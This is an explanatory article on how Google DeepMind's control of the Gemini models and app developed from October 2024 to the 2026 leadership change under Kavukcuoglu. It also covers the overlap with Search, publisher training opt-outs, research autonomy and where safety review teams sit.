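Google DeepMind has run the Gemini models and the Gemini app since October 2024, and it now also runs the tools that outside programmers use to build on the models. Search, advertising and sales to businesses stayed in other divisions. Hassabis formally led the laboratory until 5 August 2026, but Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him, had already been overseeing the models for more than a year. People disagree about what the move did. Some say it gave a research leader control of a product, which describes October 2024 well, while others say it pulled his laboratory further into Google's business, which fits what has happened since.

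### What one unit runs, and what it doesn't

After the move, Hassabis ran both the research behind Gemini and the chatbot itself. Heath's sources for *How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* all seemed to expect him to succeed Pichai one day if he wanted the job.

The developer tools are Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models, and the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use them. Logan Kilpatrick leads both, and Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* identified him as a member of Google DeepMind. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis also listed the developer teams among Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities. Programmers notice different faults from people who chat with the app, so these teams give the model trainers a second source of complaints.

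The same list left out Search. Fox still oversaw AI Overviews, AI Mode and the advertising around them, and Google Cloud still sold AI to businesses. Three divisions therefore offer customers the same models. Kilpatrick said that Search, the Gemini app, Cloud and AI Studio also share Antigravity, software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Google DeepMind can influence products it does not run, but it cannot set their priorities.

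### Where Search and the app overlap

In May 2026 Fox told the trade publication tipsheet.ai that the Gemini app is an assistant that helps people get things done during the day, while Search brings AI and the web together. PPC Land reported that he accepted a good deal of overlap between the two. The app will answer a factual question and Search will help with a purchase, even if the request nominally belongs to the other product.

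That month Google also enlarged its search box to encourage longer questions, the first redesign in 25 years, according to *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026). The change makes Search look more like a chatbot. Search Engine Land reported that Reid, who runs Search under Fox, said the two products were converging in some areas and diverging in others, and that she did not know where they would end up.

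Fox had a commercial reason to tolerate the overlap. According to notes from an internal Google meeting, probably held in autumn 2024, he preferred that Search keep its traffic, but thought his side should support losing it to Gemini because losing it to ChatGPT would be worse. The notes became an exhibit in the antitrust case over Search. A colleague said that analysis had not yet found any loss of search or advertising traffic, but she thought it was inevitable and wanted to put ads in Gemini as soon as possible. Others asked when the app should send people back to Search.

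Questions like these became harder to settle after October 2024. While Raghavan ran K and I, he oversaw the app, Search and advertising, and could have decided how much traffic one should give up to another. Since the move, only Pichai has had authority over all three. Google put the app team and the model trainers under one manager, but separated the app from the business it was most likely to disrupt.

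The two sides can still cooperate. The Universal Cart, a shopping cart that Google announced in May 2026, works in Search, the Gemini app, Gmail and YouTube. Commerce is part of Fox's division, so the cart presumably brings his teams' work into Google DeepMind's Gemini app.

### The data that Search may use

In one case, the boundary between divisions determined how Google could use publishers' web pages. Publishers can tell Google not to train its AI on their pages, but on 2 May 2025 Eli Collins, the Google DeepMind vice president who had helped to launch Bard, testified in the antitrust case that this opt-out covers only Google DeepMind. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reported that other parts of Google can still use those pages to train the models further for their own products.

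Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the US Justice Department, asked Collins whether the search organisation, once it has the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins agreed that it could, for use in search, according to Bloomberg. The people who adapt Gemini for AI Overviews might therefore be able to use an article that the people who build Gemini cannot.

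The Decoder described an internal document that listed 160 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, intended for training. Google had removed 80 billion of them because the publishers had opted out. The document dates from the summer of 2024, so the October move did not create the distinction.

Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reports that an executive acknowledged in another internal document that Google could ask publishers' permission or let them opt out of search AI directly. But according to the document, this would make training too complicated, and the matter was a "hard red line". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has since proposed letting publishers keep their content out of features such as AI Overviews.

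The testimony shows that Google's AI products do not all follow the same rules, even when they all run on Gemini. But these differences don't have to follow the organisation chart, because Google wrote the rule and could extend the opt-out to Search without moving anyone.

### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

Hassabis gained formal authority over the app in 2024, though by some accounts he had already left the daily management of the models to deputies. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer were Gemini's technical leads for much of the period that followed. Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, gradually became more important than any of them.

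Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in its early days and started its deep learning team. His best-known work there includes WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into products across the company, and he moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for the job. He kept his old role, in which he reported to Hassabis, and reported to Pichai in the new one.

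Five people told Cai that by August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Four said that some other leaders at the laboratory lost influence after his promotion. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that Hassabis had increasingly been handing over Gemini and the consumer strategy. These accounts are anonymous, but they agree, and Hassabis wrote in his August memo that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

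The table separates formal authority from daily control. The dates for Kavukcuoglu's oversight of the models are approximate.

| Period | Head of Google DeepMind | Daily control of the models | Daily control of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to early 2025 | Hassabis | Hassabis's deputies | Hsiao |
| Mid-2025 to August 2026 | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Woodward |
| Since 5 August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu | Woodward |

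On 5 August 2026 Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, reporting directly to him. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, and nobody took over the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* reports an Alphabet spokesperson's statement that Hassabis would have few direct reports. He still advises Kavukcuoglu and Woodward, but Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions.

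Dean and Vinyals left the company the same day to found a startup. Shazeer, the only other technical lead, had gone to OpenAI in June.

It is less clear why Hassabis stepped aside. Albergotti's two sources said that nobody had pushed him out. The Next Web cited the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to the laboratory suspected Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred him in a falling-out at the top. The Financial Times heard that Google's leaders were disappointed by how little attention he paid to the commercial side of AI, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026). One source of friction was his decision to make AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won him a Nobel Prize, available for free. He could have stepped aside by choice even if some colleagues were glad that he did.

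Google Cloud's leaders seem to have welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment. He was already Google DeepMind's main contact with Cloud before he moved to California, and one of Cai's sources said that Cloud's leaders expected him to ease a dispute over Google's scarce AI chips. Google DeepMind needs those chips to train models, and Cloud needs them to serve paying customers. The October 2024 move did not involve Cloud, so it did not address this dispute.

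Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is also outside the reporting lines and holds no executive title. Cai reported that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu and had used his standing to steer resources towards particular projects, including AI that can improve itself without human help. According to the Financial Times, the two men sit at neighbouring desks.

### Did researchers gain control or lose it?

In October 2024 it was reasonable to think that Google's researchers had won control of its AI products, since a scientist had taken over the Gemini app team. Meta had done the opposite earlier that year, putting its researchers under a product chief.

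Products can guide research. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, told Heath that Meta had little evidence that people used its assistant for university-level mathematics, so her teams spent much more time on reasoning about text and other media. Something similar appears to have happened at Google, even with a scientist in charge. One engineer there blamed Google's weakness in coding on a preoccupation with chat and search traffic in 2025. So what the company most needs from the combined group at the time may matter more than whether a researcher or a product manager runs it.

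The opposing view is that the app further tied the laboratory to Google's business. Cai described the August 2026 changes as a further loss of the autonomy that Google had been reducing since it bought DeepMind. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from the laboratory into Google's corporate structure. Some of the departing leaders had given their staff unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to that work.

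An engineer who spoke to Nolan called the loss of a separate chief executive a "small step", but one that continued a trend. Three engineers said that power was shifting from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Google DeepMind remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay. The spokesperson said it would also keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

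Google's reply only partly addresses the engineers' complaint, because a laboratory can keep its London offices and most of its London managers while someone in California makes the important decisions about Gemini. One of Cai's sources said that some London leaders had already lost influence over the models' technical direction. The promise of research autonomy is harder to judge. The best test will be whether scientists can still get computing power for projects that don't benefit Gemini.

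Defence work has been more contentious than geography. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers from Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. He could change the decision, although he did not work at Google DeepMind. In May a group of London staff began a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

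*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that the laboratory's efforts had failed by 2021, before Google launched its chatbot. In June 2024, four months before the app moved, PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* summarised a Bloomberg Businessweek article that found employees frustrated by the merging of the AI teams. The move probably increased the influence of Google's business on the laboratory, which now had to keep hundreds of millions of users happy. But ChatGPT and the cost of training models would have had a similar effect even if the app had stayed with Fox.

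One difference from Meta is that Google replaced Hassabis with another researcher from his own laboratory, though one whom other divisions regarded as more interested in selling things.

### Safety checks under one chief

The Gemini developers, the Gemini app team and the responsible-AI staff from Google Research all reported to Hassabis from October 2024.

This arrangement makes it easier to fix a model before release. If a tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model gives dangerous medical advice, the tester can go straight to the people who trained it, and one manager can order a fix and delay the release. Under the old structure, that might have taken an argument between two divisions. But the same manager also answers for the release date, and if he decides to go ahead, the tester has nobody below Pichai to appeal to. A separate safety team can object more freely, though it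 may hear about the problem later.

Critics of Google DeepMind pointed to Gemini 2.5 Pro as a possible example. All the app's users had the model by the end of March 2025, but Google did not publish its model card until mid-April. A model card describes a model and its test results, including those for safety. Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. The delay meant that millions of people could use the model before outside experts could read even a summary of the results, though it does not show that Google skipped the tests.

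There is no direct evidence that the October move caused the late card, although a faster release schedule was one of the move's aims. Google DeepMind was already building the models before the app team arrived, and the decision to treat an "experimental" release as exempt did not depend on who ran the chatbot.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. The laboratory said it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Such limits make it harder for outsiders to check Google's methods, including those for safety. The evidence that the move led to these limits is weak, because competition with OpenAI would give the laboratory a reason to keep useful ideas to itself even if it did not own the Gemini app.

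In late August 2026 Google began to undo part of the arrangement. It planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's new boss would not have to ship Gemini, but some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that they also worried about losing access.

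Google had made a similar move in 2022, when it put RESIN, a team that reviewed AI projects against the company's principles, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said this would centralise oversight across its products, but some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A policy division has its own reasons to play down a risk, since it must defend the company to governments. The 90 people who moved in 2026 gained some distance from the managers who set Gemini's release dates, but they will need those managers' cooperation to see a model before it is finished.
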